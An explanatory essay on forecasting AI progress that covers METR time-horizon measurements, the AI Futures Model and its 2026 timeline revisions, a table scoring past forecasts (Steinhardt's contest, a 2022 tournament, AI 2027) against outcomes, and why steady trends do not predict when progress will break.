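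As of late November, the original forecast looks better than the correction. But METR measured the 27 hours on a different and harder set of tasks, so models might well have scored higher on tasks like the old ones. The old set had too few long tasks to settle the question. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest at least some of the time, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours with that set were unreliable.

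### Simulating the feedback

The best-known simulation is the AI Futures Model. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In outline, the model repeats four steps:

1. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency determine effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines how much of the work of AI research AI can do.
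3. AI's work and that of human researchers, together with experimental compute, determine how fast algorithms improve.
4. The better algorithms raise effective compute, and the next round begins.

The hardest part is deciding how much effective compute AI needs to do a given job. The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute needed for this milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any would. People also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster and faster as effective compute rises, and this disagreement alone can produce vastly different forecasts.

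In August 2026, they therefore added two other ways to set the point, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times as fast software engineers work with AI as without it. They prefer uplift. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they subtract 1 and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, the uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half. They extend the trend to the uplift they would expect from an automated coder. Uplift has the advantage of measuring real work, but companies' estimates of it rely heavily on what employees report.

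Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons. METR's new data led Kokotajlo to cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one.

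The forecast date depends on the assumed doubling time and the target horizon. Getting from an 80% horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings. That is five years at 5.5 months per doubling and about three years and eight months at 4 months. Raising the target to three working years adds 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months.

The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that moves by a year or more in three months mostly reflects the latest data. That isn't a fault, but METR's estimate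 is very uncertain.

### Forecasts with dates that have passed

In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, with the first answers due in June 2022. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts on various risks and for superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions. The table shows some of the results, the forecasts of time horizons, and two predictions from *AI 2027*.

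| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, competition mathematics (MATH), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's contest, recognizing actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, images altered to fool a model, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| 2022 tournament, AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
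| *AI 2027*, fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), summer 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 25 minutes in August 2025 |
| METR's first trend, 50% time horizon, November 2026 | 6 hours | up to 27 hours |
| Cotra in January 2026, 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | up to 27 hours in November |

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were close on video and too optimistic about altered images, where progress almost stopped. Their worst miss was in mathematics. The best score had been about 7%, and they expected it to reach 50% only in 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early. Most of its gain came from training on a large amount of mathematical text and writing out its reasoning, a change of method that could not have been predicted from the trend in earlier scores.

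The 2022 tournament had similar results. On its four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Skill in forecasting elections and wars didn't carry over well to AI, and knowing the field helped only somewhat.

More recent surveys put the groups in the same order. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Advances those leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which simply extrapolated the trends of early 2025, were also too low.

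*AI 2027* is the main example of a forecast that erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace, so changes the scenario put 12 months away took about 18. With more data, the estimate rose to about 0.75 by July 2026. The result also depends on the method of averaging, since the median of the individual predictions was 0.84. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

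The two predictions in the table did worse than this average. When the scenario came out, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64%, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario had it rising 21 points by the end of August, but it rose 11. According to another comment there, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was far below the scenario's accelerating curve, which reached 4 hours at the end of the year.

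Naam finds a much larger gap using data from real work. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizon is 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. This is a harsh test because the scenario's curve was for benchmark tasks, which are cleaner than real ones.

*AI 2027* may have been too slow, though, in predicting how soon AI would speed up research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is now speeding up the company's progress about 1.7-fold. The scenario expected that speedup five months later. If both results are right, AI became useful for research before it was as capable as the scenario assumed. But METR's estimate could be too high, in which case the scenario may not have been too slow.

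A forecast can also be right about the pace of AI progress but wrong about other developments in the field. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from an influential 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. Three are on track, four are undecided, and the only clear miss is the prediction that models with openly available weights would fall far behind.

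### Why a good record doesn't date the next break

While a trend is steady, anyone who extends it will be right. Suppose the pace of AI progress changes once every five years on average, and a forecaster predicts every January that it won't change that year. The forecaster will be right about four years out of five without knowing what causes the changes. Adding more steady years to the record improves the estimate of the slope but helps very little in predicting when the slope will change.

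METR's first trend had held from 2019 to early 2025, over about ten doublings, and METR was right that an exponential curve fitted the data best. Neither the long record nor the good fit helped predict the next 20 months, because the pace had already changed. Steinhardt's forecasters faced the same problem just before Minerva.

Breaks are also too rare for anyone to build a record of predicting them. The ECI series contains one likely break in four years, and Epoch AI's range for its date covers 17 months even in hindsight. Forecasts based on causes can at least give a reason to expect a change, such as limits on spending or AI's growing share of research, but being right about the cause doesn't guarantee being right about the date. CSET correctly expected growth in training compute to slow but was wrong about how soon developers would have to stop relying on more compute. *AI 2027* has so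 far been late on some measures and early on another.

Forecasters would probably not notice a slowdown right away either. If the ECI's growth fell tomorrow from 15.5 points a year to its old rate of 8.3, the record score would be only about 7 points below the current trend after a year. The confidence interval for a single leading model is about 6 points wide, so people could still reasonably disagree at the end of 2027 about whether AI progress had slowed.
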